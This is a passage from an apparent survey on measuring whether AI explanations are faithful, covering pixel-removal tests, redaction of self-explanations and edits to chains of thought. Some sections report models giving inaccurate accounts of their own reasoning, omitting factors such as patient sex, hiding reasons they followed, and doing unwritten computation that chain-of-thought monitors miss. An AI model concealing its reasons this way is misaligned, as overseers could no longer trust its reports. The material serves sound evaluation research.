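4. Measure accuracy on the damaged test images and compare it with the accuracy after random removal.

If the method has found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall further than with random removal. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, after removing 90% of the pixels. Food 101 contains photographs of dishes, and Birdsnap contains photographs of birds.

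| Pixels removed first | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradients | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| VarGrad (with gradients) | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

With retraining, gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than chance and worse than an edge detector that had no access to the model, although all three had appeared to work without retraining. Plain gradients had passed the randomisation tests of the same year, so a method can depend on the model and still fail to find the pixels that matter.

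The three methods failed partly because the ranking ran from highest to lowest score. This put pixels with strongly negative scores last, although they may matter as much as those with strongly positive scores. When the researchers squared the scores before ranking, the methods did slightly better than chance.

VarGrad did far better. It adds random noise to an image 15 times, computes an attribution for each noisy copy and scores each pixel by how much its attributions vary. A second method, which averages the squares of the noisy attributions, did about as well. SmoothGrad, which averages them without squaring, generally did no better than a single attribution. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why the two successful methods worked, but noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

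They also ran the reverse test, which corresponds to sufficiency, by keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. It separated the methods much less clearly.

### Redundant features and a different model

One weakness of ROAR is how it handles redundant words. If a review calls the acting "superb" and later "brilliant", a retrained model can learn to rely on whichever word remains. Accuracy may stay level until both are removed, even if the original model used only "superb". Hooker and colleagues recommend removing features at several levels and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy. That works for a method that ranks the whole input, but not for an explanation that names only two words.

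The retrained model is also a different model from the one the attribution explained. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative for the original model too. Their artificial example shows how the two models can differ. They generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they started removing the four informative features. The researchers counted this in ROAR's favour.

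But the formula they used adds the same random disturbance, at different strengths, to all 16 features. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The original model relied on those 12 features to do this, so it lost accuracy when they were removed. A retrained model can instead cancel the disturbance by comparing the four informative features with one another. ROAR correctly identified which features carried information about the label, but missed the original model's use of the other 12. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to explain one particular model.

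### The advantage of blurry maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that a map can get a better ROAR score after losing information about the model. Their argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Suppose someone blurs an attribution map A to get a new map Ã, without looking at the model again. Then

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

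where Z stands for the model and the attribution method, X is the image, and I is the amount of information that the map contains about Z once the image is known. Blurring can remove information about the model but cannot add any. If ROAR measured how well a map reflects the model, blurring should not systematically improve the score.

They prove that a better score is possible with an image of two pixels whose label always equals the first pixel. The original map ranks either the first or the second pixel higher with equal probability, depending on Z, so removing the higher-ranked pixel destroys the label information only half the time. A map that always ranks the first pixel higher contains no information about Z, but removing its top pixel always destroys the label information, so replacing every original map with this one improves the ROAR score.

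The effect also appeared in real images. Song and colleagues compared processed and unprocessed maps on three datasets, with nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons, and max-pooling, which replaces each value with the highest one nearby, improved it in 74. Many of the differences were small. ROAD, a variant of ROAR intended to reduce confounds, showed the same pattern.

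The reason seems to be the shape of the removed area. Nearby pixels resemble one another, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole. On photographs of 200 bird species, removing 90% of the pixels at random left an accuracy of 62%, while removing one random rectangle of the same total area left 5%. VarGrad's tendency to remove whole objects may therefore explain part of its success. An evaluator who uses ROAR should compare each method with random removal of both individual pixels and patches shaped like those the method removes.

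Text has a similar problem. Deleting the clause "but the acting is superb" does more damage than deleting the same number of words scattered through a long review. When an explanation cites a clause, a fair control is to delete another clause of about the same length.

### Redacting the words that a model lists

Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 modified datasets, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Nobody could do this with a large language model, and evaluators outside the company that made it usually can't retrain it even once. Many models also return only text, without the probabilities used to calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a confidence score instead, but the scores were poorly calibrated, and ChatGPT tended not to choose between "positive" and "negative" when important words were missing.

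Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used this reluctance to measure faithfulness. A model classified a text, with "unknown" as one of the permitted answers. In a separate chat, it listed the words that anyone would need to determine the answer. The researchers replaced those words with "[REDACTED]", since deleting them would have left ungrammatical sentences. They then asked for a classification in a new chat, so that the model's earlier responses were not in its context. They counted the explanation as faithful if the model could no longer classify the text. In a variant, the model made the redactions itself.

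The models dated from 2023: Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. Each had four tasks:

- IMDB: judging whether a film review was positive or negative
- bAbI-1: answering a question about a very short artificial story
- MCTest: answering multiple-choice questions about a longer story
- RTE: deciding whether a passage implied a given statement

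No model did well on everything. The larger Llama 2 gave faithful word lists for RTE and bAbI-1 but not for the other two tasks. The smaller Llama 2 and the smaller Falcon did very poorly. Mistral, though no larger than those two, was far better than every other model at listing the important words in IMDB film reviews. When the models redacted the text themselves, the larger Falcon led on IMDB and MCTest but did worse than the smaller Falcon on bAbI-1. Rewording the prompts made little difference for the larger Llama 2, the only model on which the researchers tried every variation.

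Madsen and colleagues concluded that users should not trust self-explanations in general. Their results support this, because a good score on one task did little to predict the score on another. However, the scores cover only part of each model's behaviour, because the researchers discarded texts that the model had misclassified and replies in which it refused to explain. Two models' scores may therefore rest on quite different sets of texts.

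In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) repeated the test with Tulu-2, a family of models built on Llama 2. They asked for the single most important word, so a model couldn't pass by listing half the text. Redacting that word changed the answer in 12% to 25% of cases, depending on the task and the size of the model. When the model could list any number of words, redacting them changed its judgement of short social media posts in 22% of cases for the smaller model and 23% for the larger one.

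Redacting the words that the models named changed the answer in only 12% of cases for the smaller model and 13% for the larger one, but the highest possible scores were also low. Doi and colleagues redacted every word in turn to find the one whose loss most lowered the probability of the original answer. Because the posts had only two possible labels, this was the word most likely to change the answer. Redacting it did so in only 34% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. In about two thirds of the posts, then, even the most influential word would have failed the test. A score of 12% therefore does not mean that 88% of the explanations were wrong, although both models still scored well below what was possible.

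There is less evidence about newer models, but *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) includes Claude 4.6. The models had to decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as one product in two shops. The study asked them which parts of the records mattered most and, separately, for an edit that would reverse the decision. Some models' edits changed parts they had rated as less important. Claude 4.6 was more consistent across different prompts. This test compares one self-explanation with another, so a model could do well with explanations that are consistent but wrong. The result is at least evidence that findings from 2023 models can't be assumed to hold for newer ones.

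### Why the answer often stays the same

A failed test can be hard to interpret, as an example from Madsen and colleagues shows. A reviewer called a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly "awful" and "the worst film I have seen in a long time", and complained that it seemed to be set in America and gave Kelly an Irish accent. The larger Llama 2 rated the review as negative, and its explanation listed "awful" and "worst". With both words redacted, the model still answered "negative", so the explanation counted as unfaithful.

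But the redacted review still contained the complaints about the setting and the accent, and most people would also have called it negative. The two words may well have caused the original answer, with the complaints leading to the same answer once those words were removed. The model was asked for words without which nobody could determine the sentiment, and its list did not meet that request, but it is much less clear that the list misdescribed how the model reached its answer.

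When the same model redacted the review itself, it removed "Kelly", "America" and "Irish" and left "awful" and "worst" in place. This explanation is much worse, but it got the same result because the test has only two outcomes. Comprehensiveness might have distinguished the two explanations, since removing "awful" and "worst" would probably have lowered the model's confidence even though the answer stayed the same.

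The answer can also survive because the model guesses the missing word, as it might guess "superb" from the "but" before it.

Background knowledge has a similar effect. Suppose a passage states that Paris is the capital of France, and the model says that it answered "Paris" because of that sentence. With the sentence redacted, the model will still answer "Paris", whether it first got the answer from the passage or from memory. Invented facts, like those that Guo and colleagues used, avoid this problem.

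An explanation can also pass the test when it names too many words. In one RTE example, the statement said that Microsoft's Hotmail had raised its storage capacity to 250MB. The model redacted "Hotmail" and "250MB", but also the irrelevant names of three rival companies. It then answered "unknown" and passed, because the test does not penalise unnecessary redactions.

The mark itself may also prompt the answer "unknown". If a model gives that answer for any text with several words blacked out, its explanations will look faithful whatever words they name. An evaluator can check for this by redacting the same number of other words instead. If the model answers "unknown" just as often, redacting the words named in its explanation had no special effect.

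Madsen and colleagues argue that redaction marks did not put the inputs out of distribution, because the results were similar when a model wrote the redacted text itself. This similarity is weak evidence, since a model can write an unusual text on request without having learned to classify one. Language models were probably trained on many redacted documents, so the mark may be less unusual for them than grey pixels are for an image classifier, but how unusual it is needs to be measured for each model.

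### Replacing retraining

Some researchers avoid repeated retraining by training a model once to handle missing words. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) trains a classifier on ordinary texts and on copies with most of their words removed at random, so shortened inputs are much more like its training data. Unlike ROAR, this method can test a single explanation of a single prediction, because the evaluator tests the same model that made the prediction.

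*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) develops a similar idea and includes a check of whether it works. If every word of a text is masked, a classifier can do no better than predict the most common label. Classifiers trained in the usual way did worse than this baseline, so the masks were misleading them. Classifiers whose training included masked text matched the baseline. They lost no accuracy on intact texts, though they needed about twice as much training and learned two of the tasks unreliably. An evaluator can run the same check on a chatbot by submitting a fully redacted review. If the chatbot confidently answers "negative", redaction tests of that model can't be trusted.

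Another option, which takes less computation, is to correct the model's outputs. *Missingness bias* is the systematic shift in a model's predictions caused by the marks for missing content. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear correction to its logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. This reduced the bias in the models tested, but other types of model may need more than a linear correction. The method also requires access to the logits, which companies often withhold from users of their language models.

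Evaluators can also translate an input instead of deleting words from it. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) gave multilingual models the same sentences in English and four other languages, and checked whether an attribution method gave matching words similar scores. One gradient method's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 between languages, compared with 0.04 for LIME. LIME had done best in DeYoung and colleagues' deletion tests, so the choice of test affects which method looks faithful. Translation avoids damaged inputs because a translation is an ordinary sentence, but scores that agree between two languages could still be wrong in both.

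*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions. *Agreement* requires the attribution to predict, within a set tolerance, how the output will change when someone alters the input or the model's internal state. *Validity* requires the model to have trained on alterations of that kind. By this definition, deleting words from the input of an ordinary chatbot, which hasn't trained on such deletions, gives no valid evidence about faithfulness.

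They built an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to meet the standard. It learned language by reconstructing texts with anywhere from none to all of their words masked, so a missing word is a normal input for it. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The drawbacks of this approach seem modest for a developer who plans for it from the start, but it doesn't help anyone evaluating a model that somebody else has already trained.

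Masked training also leaves one of the earlier problems unsolved, and may make it worse. A model that has learned to reconstruct missing words will be good at guessing that "superb" or a similar word belongs after "but the acting is". Its answer will then reflect that guess instead of confusion about a damaged sentence. The deletion test therefore measures how much "superb" adds to what the model can infer from the rest of the review. That quantity is well defined and useful, but a word can score low on it and still have been the model's reason for its answer.

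The validity requirement is probably too strict for every test. A language model may handle a kind of input well without specific training on it, and the check with fully redacted text can provide some evidence of that. Without that evidence, a changed answer after redaction is hard to interpret, and an unchanged answer is hard to interpret even with it.

### Reasons that name no input word

Deleting words can't fully test an explanation that describes a relation between them. For example, in "The praise for the acting outweighs the complaint about the plot", the praise is the word "superb" and the complaint is the word "thin". If the evaluator redacts both words and the model answers "unknown", the explanation could be true, or the model could have looked only at "superb". Reordering the words is a better test. "The acting is superb, but the plot is thin" contains the same nine words, and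 the model's rating should fall if it gives more weight to whatever follows "but".

Other reasons are even harder to test by removing words. A reason might refer to something absent from the text, such as the fact that the reviewer never called the film dull, or to general knowledge about how critics write. It might also refer to the review's sarcastic tone, a property of the whole text that may not depend on any one word.

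When an explanation names a kind of wording as the reason, an evaluator can keep that wording and mask everything else. *LEX-EC* (2026) does this for models that judge people's personalities from their writing. It keeps function words such as "the" and "but", words about emotion and thinking, and the structure of the text, and replaces all other words with underscores. In this sufficiency test for a whole category of evidence, if the model's judgements still follow the same pattern, the writing style alone was enough to produce it.

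The study also found that the models' explanations varied with the prompt. The models gave linguistic reasons in 113 of 226 cases when asked simply to explain their judgements, and in 153 when asked for linguistic reasons. An evaluator who tests only the explanation from one prompt may be testing a reason that the prompt suggested.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to remove an idea instead of a word. *NeuroFaith* (2025) identifies the key concepts in a model's explanation and tests inside the model whether they influence the prediction. For the film review, an evaluator might look for the internal pattern that represents sarcasm, suppress it and see whether the rating changes. This can test reasons that deleting words cannot, but the evaluator must have found the right pattern. If the rating stays the same, the explanation may be false, or the evaluator may have suppressed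 something other than sarcasm. Steerling-8B has built-in variables for thousands of named concepts, which makes the concepts easier to find, though a variable labeled "sarcasm" could also represent other things.

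## Corrupting or deleting the written reasoning

Deletion tests change the input that an explanation is about. With a chain of thought, an evaluator can also keep the question fixed, edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Saliency maps and post-hoc explanations can't be tested this way because they are produced after the prediction and cannot affect it.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small language models on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, in an arithmetic where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. Suppose an evaluator replaces the 18 in the middle step with 50. A model that works stepwise will use the edited step and answer 31, while one that skips the step will work from the original expression and still answer 96. Before the edit, both write the same correct chain, so nobody could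 tell them apart by reading it. The models learned to work stepwise when few of the middle steps in their training data contained errors, and to skip the step when many did.

### Influencing an answer and describing its cause

Reasoning can influence an answer without correctly describing how the model reached it. Suppose the film review carried a critic's name, and the model had learned that this critic is usually generous. The name could lead the model to write "So the overall verdict is favourable", and that sentence could lead it to answer "positive". Reversing the sentence would change the answer, so the reasoning has influence, but the reasoning never mentions the critic.

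Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a real case in medical diagnosis. Qwen3-8B read patients' records and chose among 10 thyroid conditions. The researchers measured how often the model diagnosed correctly with the patient's sex in the record (p₁) and with that line removed (p₀). The fraction (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ is a lower bound on the share of correct diagnoses that depended on the patient's sex. If the rates were 50% and 40%, at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses would have depended on the patient's sex.

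The actual figure was at least 19% for sex, and at least 24% for a field labelled "query on thyroxine". A second model read the chains of thought and found that Qwen almost never gave either as a reason. The comparison assumes that a factor with this much effect is important enough to mention. This is debatable in borderline cases, but here Qwen hardly mentioned the factors at all.

A similar gap can appear between a chain of thought and a later explanation. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an expected entry, such as Einstein, that appeared more than 99% of the time. When the researchers inserted a thought about avoiding that entry into the model's reasoning, its frequency fell by 56 to 93 percentage points. They then asked why the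 entry was missing. The models admitted the reason in 1% to 18% of cases when the inserted thought cited hatred of humans, and in 14% to 71% when it gave a milder reason. The experiment shows that a thought can strongly influence an answer without the model admitting it afterward, though models may be more open about thoughts they wrote themselves.

### Four ways to edit the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced four tests, each designed to rule out one way reasoning could be unfaithful. They ran the tests on a 175-billion-parameter chatbot whose chains of thought averaged four sentences.

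In early answering, the evaluator cuts the chain after each sentence, starting with no reasoning, and asks the model for an answer each time. If a shortened chain leads to a different answer from the full chain, that counts in favour of faithfulness, because it shows that the model had not settled on its answer before it wrote the rest. If the answer is the same after one sentence as after five, the last four probably played no part in choosing it.

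Another model adds a mistake to one sentence of the reasoning, and the model under test continues from there. A changed answer is again evidence of faithfulness, because it shows that the model used the written reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2%. When the added mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

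With paraphrasing, by contrast, an unchanged result counts in favour of faithfulness. Another model, which has not seen the question, rewords the beginning of the chain, and the model under test continues from the reworded text. If accuracy falls even though the meaning is the same, the original wording may have contained information that human readers cannot see. Lanham and colleagues did not reword whole chains, because the last sentence usually states the answer and a reworded version would still reveal it.

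The filler test replaces the entire chain of reasoning with dots. A language model does some computation for every token, or piece of text, so a row of dots lets it do more computation without writing any reasoning. If the dots made it more accurate than it is with no reasoning at all, the model could be doing useful work that it never writes down, so finding no improvement counts in favour of faithfulness.

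### Results by task and model size

The chatbot did well on two of the tests. Paraphrasing made almost no difference to its accuracy, and dots did not improve it on any task. The results for early answering and added mistakes varied greatly by task. The scores in this table are roughly the average share of answers that changed across all the points where the researchers cut or corrupted the chain.

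| Task | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
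| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA, but fewer than 10% on each of the three science sets. Changing more answers did not consistently bring larger gains in accuracy. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

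Lanham and colleagues also compared how often models of different sizes changed their answers when all the reasoning was removed. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, the reasoning made less difference as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. The researchers suggested using a less capable model where faithful reasoning matters. However, a more capable model needs less help with the same question, so these results measure how much the models needed their reasoning more than how accurately it described what they did.

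### Newer models

Developers now train reasoning models to think at length before they answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) repeated the early-answering test on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They also had another model read each partial chain and judge whether the chain had indicated an answer yet. On MMLU, where most questions require recall, the reasoning models could give their final answers early in the chain, well before the reader model could find them in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the reasoning models' early answers and the reader model's judgments improved at more similar rates.

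The researchers measured the mismatch as the difference between the slopes of the two accuracy curves. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.334 and 0.185, so a larger mismatch between the text and the model's answers remained on the harder questions. Comparing the model's early answers with what a reader can find in the text improves on the 2023 test, which would give the same early-answering score to a model that states its answer in the first sentence and one that conceals it for two pages.

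The filler result no longer holds for all models. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, answering competition maths problems without reasoning, improved from 45% to 51% when given filler such as a row of numbers. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found larger gains in Kimi K2.5. Given examples to imitate, the model usually wrote the filler itself. Its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. Filler placed before the question did not help.

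These gains vary a great deal. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a sequence of Fibonacci numbers slightly improved Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication, while lists of animals or fruits reduced its accuracy to almost zero. Some filler apparently changes how the model interprets the task, as well as giving it more computation. The gains show that some models can do useful work that they don't write down, but not how much of it happens during an ordinary chain of thought.

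Tests that insert errors have a different problem, because the position of the answer in the text can decide the result. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models worked solutions to school maths problems and corrupted one third of each solution at a time. Errors in the last third reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B from 97% to 21%, while errors in the first or middle third did not reduce it. However, the solutions ended with a sentence stating the answer, such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia removed that sentence, corrupting the last third only reduced accuracy from 96% to 92%, so the larger drop does not show that the important reasoning comes last.

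Garcia then combined correct and incorrect reasoning with correct and incorrect final sentences. The model was 95% accurate when wrong reasoning ended with the right answer, and 40% accurate when correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer, so it was mostly copying the last line. This tendency was strong in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters but almost absent in Qwen 2.5-32B, which adopted the wrong final answer in 1% of cases. The models did sometimes use the earlier steps. On artificial problems whose solutions did not restate the answer, errors in the first third of the solution reduced Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%.

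Lanham and colleagues' version is less prone to this problem because the model writes its own ending after the inserted mistake. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids it by deleting everything after the corrupted step. Tests that leave the rest of the chain in place need a check like Garcia's. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found the same sensitivity across languages. Cutting off the end of a chain did less damage than inserting a wrong final value, which models often copied.

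### Making a model forget a step

Editing the text leaves the model's knowledge intact, so the model may be able to restore whatever the evaluator removed. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) edits the model instead. Suppose a model answers that a metal spoon conducts heat better than a wooden one, and its reasoning includes "Metals are good conductors". If the model changes its answer after it is made to forget this fact, the sentence described knowledge that the model was using.

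Their method, FUR (Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps), works as follows:

1. The model writes a chain of thought, and the evaluator splits it into sentences.
2. The evaluator trains a copy of the model to make one of those sentences less probable, adjusting only the weights thought to store facts.
3. The copy answers the same question without any written reasoning.
4. The evaluator repeats this for every sentence, starting from the original model each time. If forgetting any one of them changes the answer, the chain counts as faithful.

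Tutek and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Depending on the model and the question set, unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of questions, and adding mistakes to the text changed it for 16% to 65%. Unlearning gave the higher figure in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The researchers treat their figures as a lower bound, because a model may have several routes to the same answer, and unlearning one true reason may then leave the answer unchanged.

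Like ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test for attributions, FUR changes the weights and then measures the effect. But FUR makes a small change to the model that gave the explanation instead of training a new one, so its result is better evidence about that model. It also avoids strange inputs because it leaves the question unchanged.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) resembles ROAR more closely. It trained models on maths problems with the written reasoning swapped between unrelated problems. The models still solved 82% of problems like those in their training data, although they never wrote a valid chain. Like ROAR's retrained networks, they had learned another way to get the answer, so the result doesn't show how a model trained on proper reasoning would reach its answers.

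The main risk with FUR is that unlearning will damage more than its target. Tutek and colleagues checked this by asking each altered model 20 other questions from the same set, and about 95% or more of the answers stayed the same. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.3 points at most. These checks rule out widespread damage, but not damage confined to the topic of the question. Unlearning an irrelevant sentence about the same topic would be a useful control. Unlearning was also incomplete, reducing the probability of the target sentence by 19% to 72% on average.

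Some sentences in a chain state the answer. In one example from the paper, unlearning such a sentence lowered the probability of the answer, which would be expected even if the stated reasons were not the real ones. Because a chain passes if even one sentence succeeds, sentences that state the answer could inflate the score. Evaluators should report results without these sentences.

FUR can only test knowledge the model has put into words. If a patient's sex influenced a diagnosis but the reasoning never mentioned it, FUR has no sentence about it to unlearn, and the reasoning can still pass because of the medical facts it does contain. The questions were also factual, because facts are easier to erase than arithmetic skills. The method only applies when the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning, so *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which later used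 FUR, reports the number of usable questions separately. Because of this restriction, FUR complements the tests that edit text, which are most informative when the model can't answer without its reasoning.

### Tracing information from the prompt to the answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, look for measures that work on any task without a specially designed corruption. In their view, information should pass from the prompt P through the chain of thought C to the answer A, with no shortcut from P to A. They define three requirements:

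- *Sufficiency*: the chain determines the answer, so H(A | C), the uncertainty about A given C, is low.
- *Completeness*: the prompt adds almost nothing once the chain is known, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- *Necessity*: changing the chain changes the answer.

Sufficiency and necessity resemble the older measures for input words, which keep or remove the selected words. Completeness is an added measure of whether the chain leaves out anything in the prompt that helps predict the answer. If a hint in the prompt changed the answer but the chain omits it, someone who had read only the chain would predict the answer better after also seeing the prompt.

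The researchers estimate sufficiency by giving the chain to another model and measuring its uncertainty about the answer. For the other two, they block parts of the model's attention, the mechanism through which it draws on earlier text. When the answer can't draw on the prompt directly, the model produces a distribution p(A | C). When it can't draw on the chain, it produces p(A | P). They compare each with the normal distribution:

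completeness gap = D_KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C))

necessity = D_KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P))

D_KL is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. A faithful chain should have a small completeness gap and a high necessity score. Jia and colleagues also use gradients to measure how sensitive the answer is to each token. The chain should account for a large share of the total sensitivity and the prompt for a small share.

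They checked the measures on science questions where adding a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so they expected Qwen to score as more faithful. It did on the uncertainty measure and both gradient measures. The necessity measure based on blocked attention ranked the models the other way, since hiding the reasoning chain changed Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's.

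This may be because the hint was still visible in the prompt. A model that openly follows a hint may give the same answer from the hint alone, which makes its honest reasoning look unnecessary. Jia and colleagues concluded that this measure is unreliable by itself. The completeness gap was also flawed, because it varied with how certain the model was of its answer. The researchers therefore rely mainly on gradients.

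The evidence for the gradient measures is limited. It comes from ranking only two models, which a meaningless measure would have an even chance of getting right. Gradients can also miss an input whose effect has levelled off, as they did for attributions. Blocking attention stops the answer from drawing directly on the hint, but the hint can still affect the answer through the chain. The model has already read the prompt when it writes the chain, so its internal state at each word of the chain can contain information about the hint that the words do not express. The uncertainty measure avoids this problem because the other model receives only the text.

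### Easy questions and redundant reasoning

An unchanged answer may only mean that the question was easy. Most language models could rate "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" without any reasoning, so deleting the reasoning wouldn't change the rating, even if the reasoning was entirely accurate. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes between a model's need to think out loud and its tendency to do so when it doesn't need to. Tests that corrupt the reasoning can detect whether a model needs it, but on an easy question they can't distinguish an accurate account from an invented one.

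Corrupting the reasoning is uninformative if the model does about as well without it, so researchers usually start by asking the question with no reasoning supplied. Qwen 2.5-3B solved only 6% of Garcia's maths problems that way, compared with 97% when it had the worked solution. Easy questions therefore can't explain why it ignored errors in the first two thirds of the solution.

Redundancy needs a separate check because the model can recover from an error in one fact or number if the correct version also appears elsewhere in the chain or in the question. Corrupting every mention at once deals with repetition within the chain.

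A capable model may also detect and correct the error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) removed the question and left only the corrupted reasoning, so the models could not start over. They still sometimes reached the correct answer, especially the larger ones. They must have used the reasoning to do so, but an added-mistakes test would have counted the unchanged answer as evidence that they had not used it.

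Choosing hard questions solves the problem of easy ones, but it does not guarantee that the reasoning will be informative. Some researchers have hoped it would help, because a model that needs written reasoning to reach an answer can omit less of it. Bürger and colleagues tested this by keeping only the thyroid cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning. The model still did not mention the influence of the patient's sex.

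The model might have needed its reasoning for the laboratory values and considered the patient's sex only at the end. To check, the researchers added the patient's sex to reasoning the model had written without it, at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect, and about 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore came through the reasoning, where the information changed what the model wrote but was not given as a reason. These chains of thought would have scored nearly perfectly on a deletion test, because the model almost never reached the correct diagnosis without them.

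## Planting a known cause and seeing whether it is mentioned

Bürger and colleagues had to discover that a patient's sex influenced a model's diagnoses before they could check whether the model mentioned it. An evaluator can instead plant a cause, confirm that it changed the answer, and check whether the explanation mentions it. The evaluator still doesn't know the full correct explanation, but knows at least one thing it should contain.

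### Features planted in image classifiers

Researchers who tested saliency maps planted the cause during training. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduced SMERF, a benchmark of small images with a black background and up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The researchers chose the rule that set the labels. Under one rule, the label was 1 whenever the large box was present, so the letter and the small box were irrelevant. Under a harder rule, both boxes had to be present. They trained a network on each of seven rules and confirmed that it had learned the rule, not a shortcut, by testing it on new images with every relevant combination of objects.

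A correct saliency map should concentrate on the objects that the rule uses, and Kim and colleagues set the pass mark at half of the total attribution falling on those objects. For the two rules that depended on a single object, most methods passed on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backprop did not. Every method did worse on the other five rules, which involved several objects. Integrated gradients was among the better methods, but it highlighted practically every object in the image whichever rule the network followed, so nobody could have worked out the rule from its maps. Adding an irrelevant object, which the network ignored, also drew attribution away from the relevant ones.

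Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used more realistic images. They pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty and trained a network to sort X-rays by bone age. Other networks learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They checked that each network relied on the planted feature by adding it to images from other classes, and kept the network if this moved more than 85% of its predictions to the class that went with the feature. In the normal networks used for comparison, it moved less than 10%.

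When an X-ray had the tag, the maps for the network that relied on it highlighted it. Their similarity to the correct map was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps for a normal network highlighted the tag too, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence that the network had used it. The blurred background was hard to detect with these methods even when the researchers knew to look for it. On X-rays without the tag, the maps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong with the network.

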